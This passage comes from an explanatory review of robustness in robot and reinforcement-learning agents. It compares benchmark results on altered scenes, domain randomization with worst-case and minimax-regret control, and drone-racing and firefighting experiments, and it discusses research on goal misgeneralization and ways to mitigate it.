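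Changes did more harm together than their separate effects predicted. If two changes act independently, and one leaves an agent with 80% of its successes and the other with 50%, together they should leave about 40%. Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each pair of changes and consistently found fewer successes than this calculation predicts. Testing one change at a time therefore makes a robot look more robust than it would be in a room where several things differ.

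The models seemed to tolerate reworded instructions fairly well, but worryingly, this was apparently because they often ignored the instructions. When the researchers deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero because the robot tended to go for the original object.

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Training now included the seven kinds of change, so this tested foreseen changes, yet the benefit was still uneven. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a different starting position rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

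### Why did the scores rise?

By late 2026 some models scored higher than that without training on altered scenes. Lai, Zhan and colleagues (*E0.5*, 2026) trained a model on the ordinary LIBERO tasks and reported a success rate of 88.78% on LIBERO-Plus with no further fine-tuning. When the starting position was different, the model succeeded 83.7% of the time.

The comparison table in *E0.5* gives little support to one possible explanation, that newer models learn from more robot data before they train on the benchmark. The E0.5 model had no robot pretraining. 4D-WAM had about 16,000 hours of it and scored 71.0%, while π0.5, the successor to π0, had about 10,000 hours and scored 84.4%. Two other models with none scored 77.8% and 52.6%.

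Other kinds of pretraining and the design of the model probably matter more. E0.5 starts from a network that had already learned to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images, and it learns to predict the geometry of the scene at the end of each movement. Lai and colleagues tested geometry prediction on another benchmark, RoboTwin, where the robot trains in tidy scenes and then works in randomized ones. A smaller version of the model had a 29.4% success rate in the randomized scenes when it learned to predict future geometry, compared with 16.6% when it learned to reconstruct the present scene.

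But most of the model's RoboTwin result came from something other than its two-network design. The final model reached 79.9% in the randomized scenes, while the same design reached 35.0% in the controlled comparison. The researchers trained the final model for twice as long and on randomly altered and blended images, so image variation may have contributed a good deal. They used no such alterations for LIBERO, so image variation of this kind can't explain the 88.78% there.

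Sensors can matter as much as learning. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had no camera on the robot's wrist. When they moved the external camera, the version with a wrist camera succeeded 56.4% of the time and the version without one 10.4%. The wrist camera keeps its position relative to the hand, so moving the external camera hardly affects its images.

Scores may also have risen because developers know the benchmark. LIBERO-Plus has been public since October 2025, and developers who know its seven kinds of change can choose designs that suit them, even if they never train on the altered tasks. This can't explain the whole rise, because π0.5 dates from April 2025, before the benchmark existed, and its 84.4% already covers about three quarters of the gap between OpenVLA-OFT and E0.5. The 2025 study didn't include π0.5, so part of the apparent progress between 2025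 and 2026 comes only from comparing different models.

A test with a different list of disturbances is a better check on whether familiarity explains a high score. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models against 22 disturbances, including delayed commands, missing joint readings and motion blur. Success rates fell from between 79% and 97% to between 40% and 63%. π0.5 fell from 97.0% to 62.7%, a far larger drop than on LIBERO-Plus. The two tests also differ in severity, so the gap between the drops doesn't measure the effect of familiarity alone, but it does show that a score of 84% on one list is a poor guide to performance on another. *LIBERO-MOR* did not test E0.5.

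### When the task itself changes

LIBERO-Pro, another 2025 benchmark, includes changes to what the robot has to do. One test keeps a scene from training but gives an instruction for a different task. Another keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of the objects. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO-Pro in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* to compare two models. The first, π0.5, had learned LIBERO from demonstrations. The second, Qwen3.8-27B, is a general-purpose language model that looks at the camera images and reasons in words before every movement. They trained it on LIBERO by reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations.

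| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | New task, familiar scene | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 | – | – |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 1.1 | 20.9 |
| E0.5 | 98.9 | 88.8 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Trained Qwen3.8-27B | 74.4 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 |

*Percentage of tasks completed, from Fei and colleagues for OpenVLA-OFT, Lai and colleagues for π0.5 and E0.5, and Tang and colleagues for Qwen3.8-27B.*

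On the original tasks, the reasoning model is clearly the worst of the four. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees, the reasoning model and π0.5 each lose about 12 points. When the task changes, the reasoning model loses 17 points and π0.5 loses nearly all of its score. Given a new instruction in a familiar scene, π0.5 tends to carry out the task it practised there. E0.5's advantage over π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus mostly disappears when objects swap places, shrinking to 2 points.

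Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. Their comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the much broader knowledge a general-purpose model starts with. Reasoning clearly matters to this model, though. At a setting that cut its reasoning to less than a third, its success on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

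The model also coped with more practical changes. After further practice on two tasks in another simulator, it succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. Before any robot training, it had succeeded in none. The trials used the same two tasks, so only the robot and the real world were new. The prompt described the robot, much as Kim and colleagues described the merged tools to their agents.

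### Scoring robustness separately

An agent's average success rate depends both on how well it performs under normal conditions and on how much of that performance it keeps when conditions change. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve measures to separate such factors for language-model agents. The measures cover whether an agent behaves the same way in repeated runs, withstands disturbances and fails predictably, and how severe its failures are. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly while capability had grown.

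Chen and colleagues use a simple version of the idea for robots, dividing an agent's success rate under disturbance by its success rate without disturbance. For π0.5 this is 62.7 / 97.0, or about 65%. Two of their models, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both succeed on 95% of undisturbed tasks, but the ratio is 60% for one and 52% for the other. Applied to the test with a new task in a familiar scene, the ratio is 77% for the trained Qwen model and about 1% for π0.5.

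Like a small performance gap, a high ratio doesn't guarantee a good agent, so Chen and colleagues report both success rates alongside it.

Any such score also depends on how much weight each kind of change gets. Ten of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR affect the camera images and only two affect the surroundings, so an agent that handles poor images well will look robust overall. According to *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LIBERO-Plus counts every altered task equally, which gives more weight to the kinds of change with more tasks.

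Averages can also hide a near-complete failure. OpenVLA-OFT keeps about 65% of its success under several changes to its instructions, but only 0.4% when the instruction contains distracting text. Motion blur reduces its success more gradually, to 60.5% of the original when the blur is mild, 28.6% when it is moderate and 2.2% when it is strong. Testing only mild blur would give little warning of the drop under stronger blur.

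## What do caution and variety cost? Direct comparisons

The delivery robot that always goes slowly earns 50 points per trip, 29 fewer than the 79 it would average by going fast. Whether its caution is worthwhile depends on how bad an accident on ice would be, how often ice occurs, and whether a less cautious rule would have prevented most of the accidents anyway. Supporters of varied training think a less cautious rule usually would, because an agent can't do well on average if it fails in a large share of its environments. Supporters of worst-case rules answer that an agent trained to do well on average can still fail in a small share of them.

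How well averaging protects an agent depends partly on the size of the penalty for failure. Suppose one policy earns 100 points in 95% of simulators and nothing in the rest, and another earns 90 in all of them. Averaging selects the first policy, by 95 to 90. If the first policy lost 1,000 points each time it failed, its average would drop to 45, and averaging would select the second policy, as maximin does.

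### Four controllers for one uncertain system

Linear control is a favourable case for averaging, because an unstable system has an infinite long-run cost. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied a system whose state x changes according to x′ = Ax + Bu + w, where u is the control and w is random noise. An engineer who doesn't know the numbers in A and B runs N experiments with random commands and finds the values that fit the data best. The data also give a region around this estimate that very probably contains the true values. The engineer then chooses a rule of the form u = Kx by one of three methods:

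- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as correct and uses the best rule for it.
- Domain randomization draws systems from the region and uses the rule with the lowest average cost.
- Robust control uses the rule whose largest regret over the region is smallest.

Robust control usually minimizes the largest cost, but Fujinami and colleagues minimized the largest regret because it simplified the analysis. This makes their version less cautious than ordinary maximin.

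In one of their examples, the state is a single number that follows x′ = ax + u + w, and the cost per step is x² + 1000u², which penalizes control heavily. The true value of a is 1.05, but the engineer's estimate is 1.01. Certainty equivalence gives u = −0.042x, which would stabilize the estimated system but lets deviations in the real one grow by almost 0.8% per step. Suppose the engineer also knows that a is between 0.95 and 1.07. The table compares the three methods and ordinary maximin for several true values of a.

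| True a | Best possible | Certainty equivalence (u = −0.042x) | Domain randomization (u = −0.093x) | Minimax regret (u = −0.101x) | Maximin (u = −0.142x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 13.9 | 20.1 | 41.8 | 45.6 | 67.1 |
| 1.01 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 60.6 | 64.3 | 85.6 |
| 1.05 | 112.4 | unstable | 114.7 | 112.7 | 120.4 |
| 1.07 | 152.5 | unstable | 212.2 | 184.3 | 152.5 |

*Long-run average cost per step, for noise with a variance of 1. Lower is better.*

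Domain randomization and minimax regret give similar rules. Domain randomization's rule has to be cautious here because a rule that left even a small part of the range unstable would have an infinite average cost. If the estimate of 1.01 was right, caution raises the cost by 38% with domain randomization, 47% with minimax regret and 95% with maximin. Maximin's increase is the largest because it tunes the controller entirely for a = 1.07, the hardest system in the range.

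### How fast the extra cost shrinks

With more data, the range narrows and the rules become more alike. The error in the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiments. Near the best rule, a small error in the controller adds a cost proportional to the square of that error, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ten times as many experiments leave about a tenth of the extra cost. An earlier analysis of robust control had proved only a 1/√N rate, which would require a hundred times as many experiments for the same improvement. Fujinami and colleagues proved that their version also achieves 1/N.

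The methods still differ in the constant that multiplies 1/N. Let F be the information that one experiment gives about the unknown numbers, and let H measure how steeply the cost rises when the controller is designed for the wrong numbers. If d is the number of unknowns, the main terms of the bounds are, up to fixed factors:

- certainty equivalence and domain randomization: tr(HF⁻¹)/N
- robust control: d‖HF⁻¹‖/N

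Domain randomization's bound uses the trace, tr, which adds up the contributions of all the unknowns. Robust control's bound multiplies the largest contribution, given by the norm, ‖·‖, by the number of unknowns, d, so it treats every unknown as if it were as damaging as the worst one. If three unknowns separately contribute 9, 2 and 1, the first bound contains 12 and the second contains 27. Earlier researchers had proved that no method can improve on the first bound by more than a fixed factor, so domain randomization has the best possible rate in this sense.

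The proof of that result assumes the engineer draws systems uniformly from the region that the data support, which shrinks as data accumulate. The bound also has a term proportional to the variance of the sampled systems, so an engineer who kept sampling from a wide range after collecting a lot of data would lose the guarantee of a 1/N rate.

### When data are scarce

None of these bounds applies until there are enough experiments. How many are enough depends on P, which measures how hard the real system is to control even with the best rule. In the example with a = 1.05, P is about 112. Apart from factors common to all three methods, the sufficient number grows as P¹⁰ for certainty equivalence, as the larger of P⁴ and 1/r² for robust control, and as P¹¹b¹⁶ for domain randomization. Here r is how far the system's numbers can vary while a single ordinary controller still stabilizes every version,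 and b is the strength of the control or 1, whichever is larger. The paper's running text has b¹², but its table and the supporting lemma have b¹⁶.

In the example, a general theorem guarantees only that r is at least 2 × 10⁻¹³, so 1/r² could be enormous. A direct calculation shows that r can be 0.75, which makes 1/r² less than 2, so P⁴ determines the requirement. The factor for robust control is then about 10⁸, compared with 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence and 10²² for domain randomization. These bounds give numbers that are certainly enough, but the true requirements may be far smaller, and controlling such a system does not take 10²⁰ experiments.

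The proven requirement for domain randomization is even larger than for certainty equivalence, although roboticists use randomization because it tolerates poor models. Fujinami and colleagues conjecture that its true requirement lies between those of the other two methods. They could not rule out that a controller that performs well on average over a wide range performs very badly near the real system.

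Simulations by Fujinami and colleagues support the conjecture. In 500 repetitions with a three-variable system, domain randomization and robust control stabilized the system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. Domain randomization also outperformed certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. The researchers believe that robust control's slower improvement is unavoidable, but they have proved only an upper bound on its extra cost, so a better analysis could still narrow the gap.

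The theorems also assume that the engineer knows the form of the equations and is missing only the parameter values, so they don't cover an unmodelled delay like the one that destabilized the adaptive controllers of Rohrs and colleagues. The paper leaves open whether randomization helps with effects that the equations omit, although many roboticists use it for that purpose.

### Averages and worst cases in simulated robots

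In most robot simulations, a failure lowers the total reward by a limited amount. A walking robot that falls over stops earning reward, so its average reward can stay high despite some falls.

An early comparison favoured pessimism. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, gave their agents three versions of each task, such as swinging up a pendulum 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 metres long. The robust agent acted in only one version, but at each learning step it considered the next state in all three and learned from the worst, as in the robust Bellman equation. It did better than an ordinarily trained agent on all nine tasks when tested in versions it hadn't seen. On two of these tasks, it was also compared with an agent trained by domain randomization, which had practised in all three versions, and clearly beat it.

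A "soft-robust" agent, which learned from the average of the three next states instead of the worst, also clearly beat domain randomization. This weakens the evidence for worst-case rules, because pessimism can't account for the whole advantage. Some of it may come from comparing several outcomes of the same action in the same state, which ordinary randomization never does.

The choice of tests may also have helped the pessimistic agent. In a related experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues used test pendulums 1.5 to 1.7 metres long, and the robust agent improved as its longest training pendulum came closer to those lengths. If longer pendulums are harder to swing up, a pessimistic agent concentrates on the longest training pendulum, which is the most similar to the test pendulums. An agent trained on the average lacks this advantage, and it also gets little variety from only three training versions.

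Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, measured how much robust training protects a policy and how much it reduces performance. In each of five simulated robots, they varied three properties at once, such as the friction of the ground and the masses of two body parts. They tested every policy on a grid of combinations covering the whole range. One policy came from TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the nominal model. M2TD3 adds an adversary that chooses the most damaging properties within the range. In RARL, the adversary instead pushes the robot with outside forces, and in NR-MDP it interferes with the robot's actions.

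| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

*Mean score over five robots, with ten training runs for each. In both columns, 0 is TD3's result and 1 is M2TD3's.*

Domain randomization improved worst-case performance about half as much as M2TD3 did but improved average performance 68% more, so each method did better on the measure it was trained for. The two measures have different scales, so these figures don't show how much average performance is lost for a given gain in the worst case.

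The overall figure of one half averages over large differences between robots. Domain randomization, which trains for average performance, had worst-case scores of 1.07 on HalfCheetah and 0.86 on Hopper, close to the 1 that M2TD3 reached by training for the worst case. It was almost useless on the four-legged Ant, where it scored 0.06, and on a humanoid that has to stand up, where it scored 0.04. The humanoid result is very uncertain, because scores varied between training runs by about 3 or 4 points, far more than the difference between the methods.

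Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah stays balanced when its mass or friction changes, so training for the worst case adds little. But Vinitsky and colleagues had found that the same robot did worse with domain randomization than with ordinary training. The two studies used different ranges and learning algorithms, so we can't predict from the robot alone whether randomization will help.

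The RARL and NR-MDP results show that caution can lower performance without protecting an agent against the changes it faces. The tests varied mass and friction, which neither method's adversary had directly changed during training. Compared with ordinary training, RARL improved the worst case somewhat but lowered the average, and NR-MDP did worse on both measures.

### Caution without variety

Variety has a drawback too, since the designer has to build and run many versions of the simulator. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022) avoided this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* by training in a single simulator and making the agent's estimates more pessimistic.

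Suppose the simulator predicts where a robot will be after its next step, and the value of being there is V. If the value changes by g for each centimetre of error in the prediction, and the error may be as large as α centimetres, the worst value is about

V − α|g|.

With V = 50, g = 20 and α = 0.5, the agent learns from a value of 40 instead of 50. It therefore tends to avoid situations where a small surprise would do a lot of harm, without training in any other simulator. The formula assumes that the value changes linearly, so it is accurate only for small errors. The most successful version of the method allowed larger errors in the directions that affected the value most.

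The researchers changed one physical property at a time and measured the reward that an agent exceeded in 90% of its test runs. The best version beat ordinary training in ten of twelve such tests across three tasks. Compared with ordinary training, it raised a four-legged robot's score from 684 to 970 out of 1,000 when friction was altered, but lowered a two-legged robot's score from 607 to 515 when joint damping was altered.

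They also tested the policies on a real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot. Only the cautious policy, which was trained with the penalty, could stand up. On the harder task of walking, the ordinary policy hardly moved the legs, while the cautious policy moved all four but performed much worse than in simulation. These experiments show that caution can help when the designer has only one simulator. They don't show whether caution is better than variety, because the ordinary policy was trained with neither.

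### A drone race

In drone racing, the time lost to caution can be measured in seconds. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of flying a small drone through a series of gates as fast as possible. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest flight in advance, which takes hours, and then corrects any deviation from that plan. Contouring control follows a planned path but decides during the flight how fast to move along it. The third method was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, rewarded for getting closer to the next gate and penalized for crashing.

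All three used the same simple nominal model of the drone. The researchers tested them on that model, on a more realistic simulation and on a real drone.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Realistic model | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

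*Share of successful flights, with the average lap time in brackets.*

Even the test on the nominal model included a delay, random starting positions and small changes in thrust and drag, which is why two of the controllers often failed there. The learned policy succeeded every time in that test and was only about 4% slower than trajectory tracking.

Engineers can also make trajectory tracking safer by planning the flight with less thrust than the real drone can produce, which leaves some power for corrections. Song and colleagues report that an earlier team's version, planned this way, succeeded on every flight, with an average lap of 6.12 seconds. It was 14% slower than the learned policy, which failed on 15% of its real flights. A racing team would probably choose the learned policy, but the operator of an expensive drone might prefer the slower version.

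### Was it the learning or the goal?

Song and colleagues then investigated why the learned policy was more robust. Reinforcement learning might be better at finding good solutions, or it might have had a better objective. They first gave reinforcement learning the trajectory-tracking objective, which was to stay close to the planned flight. The resulting policy followed the plan less accurately than the conventional controller, and both failed on the realistic model.

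Next they trained two policies with the same learning algorithm but different objectives. On the realistic model, the policy rewarded for following the plan failed, while the one rewarded for reaching the gates passed through every gate. Neither had trained with domain randomization, so the difference in this test came from the objective.

A drone that follows a plan for the fastest flight has little thrust in reserve, so if it falls behind, it has to try to catch up even though that may no longer be possible. A policy that only has to reach the gates can take a different path. In the experiment, it also flew nearer the centre of each gate, which left more room for error.

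The race didn't test worst-case control, although it is often described as a contest between learning and control theory. Both conventional controllers planned with one exact model and had no uncertainty set. The results show that a learned policy can beat controllers that largely ignore mismatch. A controller designed for a range of thrusts and delays might have done better than either of them, though it would have given up some speed.

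### Fighting fires in an unfamiliar place

*Brittle by Design?* (Çetinkaya, Khodadadian and Topcu, 2026) compares varied training with narrow training and with a fixed rule in simulated firefighting. The trained coordinators direct five seaplanes and five electric aircraft. Every ten minutes, the coordinator gives each aircraft one of 17 tactics, such as protecting towns or water sources. The score starts at 1 and falls with area burnt, cost, emissions and deaths. It falls by another 1 if the fire spreads beyond the map, so a score near 1 means a contained fire with little damage.

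One coordinator trained on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California where most fires are easy to contain. Another trained on fires in the Pyrenees, where most fires escape whatever the coordinator does. A third trained on both at once. Each had 150,000 practice fires in total. The fixed rule always sends the electric aircraft to protect water sources and the seaplanes to protect towns. The researchers tested the three coordinators and the fixed rule on 1,000 fires in each place, and on 1,000 fires on the Greek island of Salamis, where no coordinator had trained.

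| Coordinator | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

*Average score.*

The coordinator trained on both places did not perform measurably worse than either specialist in that specialist's own territory, although it had only about half as much practice there. This may be because it receives a label for the place, along with the weather and the position of the fire, so it can learn different tactics for each place. The linear controller had to compromise because it could use only one value of K for every system in its range.

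The order of training mattered, however. A coordinator trained on 75,000 fires in Palisades and then 75,000 in the Pyrenees scored 0.941 in Palisades and −0.006 in the Pyrenees, below the specialist in each place. It may have partly forgotten Palisades while training on the Pyrenees.

The table also allows a rough comparison of averaging with maximin. Every coordinator did worse in the Pyrenees than in Palisades, so a designer who cared only about the worse of the two places would train only in the Pyrenees. The coordinator trained only there scored 0.03 less in Palisades than the one trained on both, and no better in the Pyrenees. It was still a much better choice for Salamis than the coordinator trained in Palisades, which did worse than random tactics. Almost any tactic succeeds in Palisades, so training there does little to teach a coordinator good ones.

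On Salamis, the fixed rule beat the coordinator trained in Palisades but lost clearly to the other two. The fixed rule is a simple rule of thumb that nobody optimized for the worst case, so this result doesn't settle whether training or design works better. Çetinkaya and colleagues acknowledge that better rules might do better. They tested only one trained version of each coordinator, so the smaller differences, such as 0.824 against 0.785, may be partly due to luck in training.

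Variety within one place mattered as much as variety between places. A coordinator trained on Pyrenees fires that all started at one point scored 0.927 on fires starting there, but −0.069 when the starting point varied. The coordinator trained with varied starting points scored 0.017 on the same varied fires.

Every coordinator scored lower when the researchers made Palisades 5 °C hotter, with drier air and 20% more wind, and did no further training. The coordinator trained on both places fell from 0.973 to 0.380, and the fixed rule fell from 0.853 to 0.148. The learned coordinator's lead over the rule grew, even though it lost most of its score. Some of that loss probably has nothing to do with its training, because ten aircraft may be too few to contain some fires whatever tactics they use.

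## Does varied training teach the intended goal?

An agent can stay fully competent after its environment changes and still do the wrong thing. In a new office, the can-collecting robot that learned to go to blue bins would steer around unfamiliar furniture and recharge on time, but it would drive past every can on the desks. Tests that measure only whether an agent can still walk, navigate or call its tools therefore can't show that it learned the intended goal.

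In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues argue that a wrong goal may be more dangerous than a lost skill. An agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad situations. Supporters of varied training think it can fix goals as well as skills, because a robot that practises with cans in many places earns little reward by going to blue bins. Critics reply that some wrong goals earn full reward in every environment a designer can build.

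### The coin that moved

The best-known example comes from the platform game CoinRun, where the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

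The training was already varied in most respects. Obstacles and layouts changed from level to level, and the agents learned to handle new ones. But the coin's position never changed, and only varying it could have distinguished the goal "get the coin" from the goal "go right".

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels cut the failures to roughly a third, and larger shares reduced them further. A small amount of variety in the coin's position therefore reduced failures that training on 100,000 layouts had not prevented.

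Weaker variety in training helped less in a maze game. Agents trained with the cheese always in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brought them close to the cheese, whereas an agent that runs right in CoinRun can miss a moved coin completely.

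It is also hard to tell which proxy goal an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents had one output that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, and adding or removing a coin had no discernible effect on it. This suggests the agents' goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers let agents pass through the wall, they kept running right in all 114 trials.

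Sometimes the training reward is consistent with more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape.

To distinguish wrong goals from lost skills, the researchers proposed calculating whether an agent's path was better explained by heading efficiently for some location or by following fixed reactions to its surroundings. They tested this on artificial paths in a grid. A path to the wrong place had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for a path that wandered aimlessly from an unfamiliar start. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

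### When the exceptions are too rare

The CoinRun experiments raise the question of how many training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the proxy for an agent to learn the intended one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) answer this question for training that aims to maximize the average result. Their main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner.

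They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is best for the proxy goal can lose more than a chosen amount of the intended reward there. A maze with the cheese far from the corner is usually distinguishing. In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and let ε be the optimization error, the most that the trained policy's average return may fall below the best possible average. The first theorem is that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within ε of the best average pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

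In the proof, a mouse always goes to the corner. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the total, so the mouse's average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that tolerates an error of ε does not rule out this mouse.

Suppose 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing and training stops once the mouse is within 0.02 of the best average. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, which is within that margin. If 90% of the mazes in its working environment are distinguishing and it loses 0.8 in each of those, its average loss rises to 0.72.

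The theorem shows that such a policy can pass, but not that training will find it. Many other policies also pass, and which one an agent learns depends on what is easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or offers more frequent rewards.

Averaging is safe when the average loss is small compared with α, the fraction of levels that are distinguishing. By the same arithmetic, if the average loss over all levels is at most ε, the average loss in the distinguishing levels is at most ε/α. If ε is 0.01, that limit is 0.1 when 10% of levels are distinguishing and 0.5 when 2% are. At 1% the limit is 1, so the policy could fail completely in all of them. A designer can reduce the risk by adding distinguishing levels or by training to a lower average loss.

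### What minimax regret guarantees

Minimax regret doesn't depend on how common a level is. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret in a maze where the cheese is far from the corner, even if only one training maze in a million looks like that.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues makes this precise. If the mouse can see the whole maze, a single policy can be best in every maze, because it can respond to each one differently. That policy has no regret in any maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every maze. Its average return therefore stays within ε of the best possible, however the mixture of mazes changes between training and work, provided that every maze belongs to the set the designer specified.

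Conversely, any policy that stays within ε of the best return for every mixture must be within ε of minimax regret, even if a method other than minimax-regret training produced it.

Maximin gives no such protection. If the set includes a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero reward there. All policies then have the same worst case, so maximin ranks a mouse that looks for cheese no higher than one that doesn't. Regret in that maze is zero for every policy, because none could have done better, so the maze doesn't affect a choice based on regret.

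The guarantee is weaker for agents that can't see which environment they are in. The delivery robot had to choose a speed without knowing the floor, and medium speed had the lowest maximum regret, 40. On dry floors, where going fast has no regret, the theorem for such agents allows a loss of up to 40, but the actual loss at medium speed is 20. Reducing this loss would not improve the robot's score under minimax regret, because its maximum regret occurs on ice.

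The same ε is also much harder to achieve in one theorem than in the other. Coming within 0.01 of the best result in every maze is much harder than coming within 0.01 of the best average, and a developer who adopts minimax regret still has to find a policy that does so.

### Training where the regret is largest

Regret-based environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a training method meant to find such a policy. An adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is large, the agent practises on them, and as it improves, the adversary searches for others. Like other adversarial training, the method combines robustness by design with robustness by training.

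If a mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have the highest regret, so the adversary selects more of them until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Nobody has to identify the proxy goal in advance or label the mazes that expose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two methods of this kind. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, works as follows:

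1. Generate some new levels at random and estimate the agent's regret in each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of limited size.
3. At other times, train the agent on levels from the store and update their regret estimates.

The second method, called ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the results if their regret is high.

Both methods require a value for the best possible return in each level. The researchers estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved there so far. For comparison, they also calculated the exact value with a separate algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely in a realistic environment.

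Agents were trained with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, then tested only on distinguishing ones. With domain randomization, the mouse learned to seek the cheese reliably only when about 10% of the mazes were distinguishing. In another game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough, so the share needed varies by task.

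Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The adversaries usually achieved this by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than random sampling would.

In the third game, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted time.

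The estimate understates regret when an agent has never done well in a level. Suppose the best possible return is 3, but the agent has never earned more than 1 and earns 1 on average. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is zero, so the adversary passes over a level the agent needs. In the key game, distinguishing levels contained so few chests that an agent was unlikely to earn a high return in them by luck.

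### Levels that nobody can supply

An adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. When the training levels included none, level replay had none to select. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only in a version whose edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. If every can in a practice office stands next to a blue bin, the designer has to let the simulator move the cans and bins apart.

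The reward has to be correct in those levels too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it is, but acknowledge that written rewards may be wrong in rare cases, which is the problem inverse reward design addresses. If a reward mistakenly gives points for crossing lava, an adversary that selects lava levels will teach the agent to cross it more reliably.

When no available training level separates the goals, an agent might ask for help at work instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues, *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization with a Little Help from a Mentor*, on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. Suppose the mouse's penalty is 0.1 for asking a question and 0.8 for pursuing the wrong goal. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of being wrong is above 12.5%.

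An agent that has learned the wrong goal may have no sign of its mistake. In CoinRun, the agent's estimate of future reward hardly depended on the coin, so an agent that used this estimate to decide when to ask for help wouldn't ask when the coin moved. An agent that compared the whole image with past images might detect the change, but it might also ask for help after harmless changes, such as a new background. Danesh, Trinh and their co-authors later found that no single rule for when to ask for help worked best in all their environments.

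### A goal that every training environment rewards

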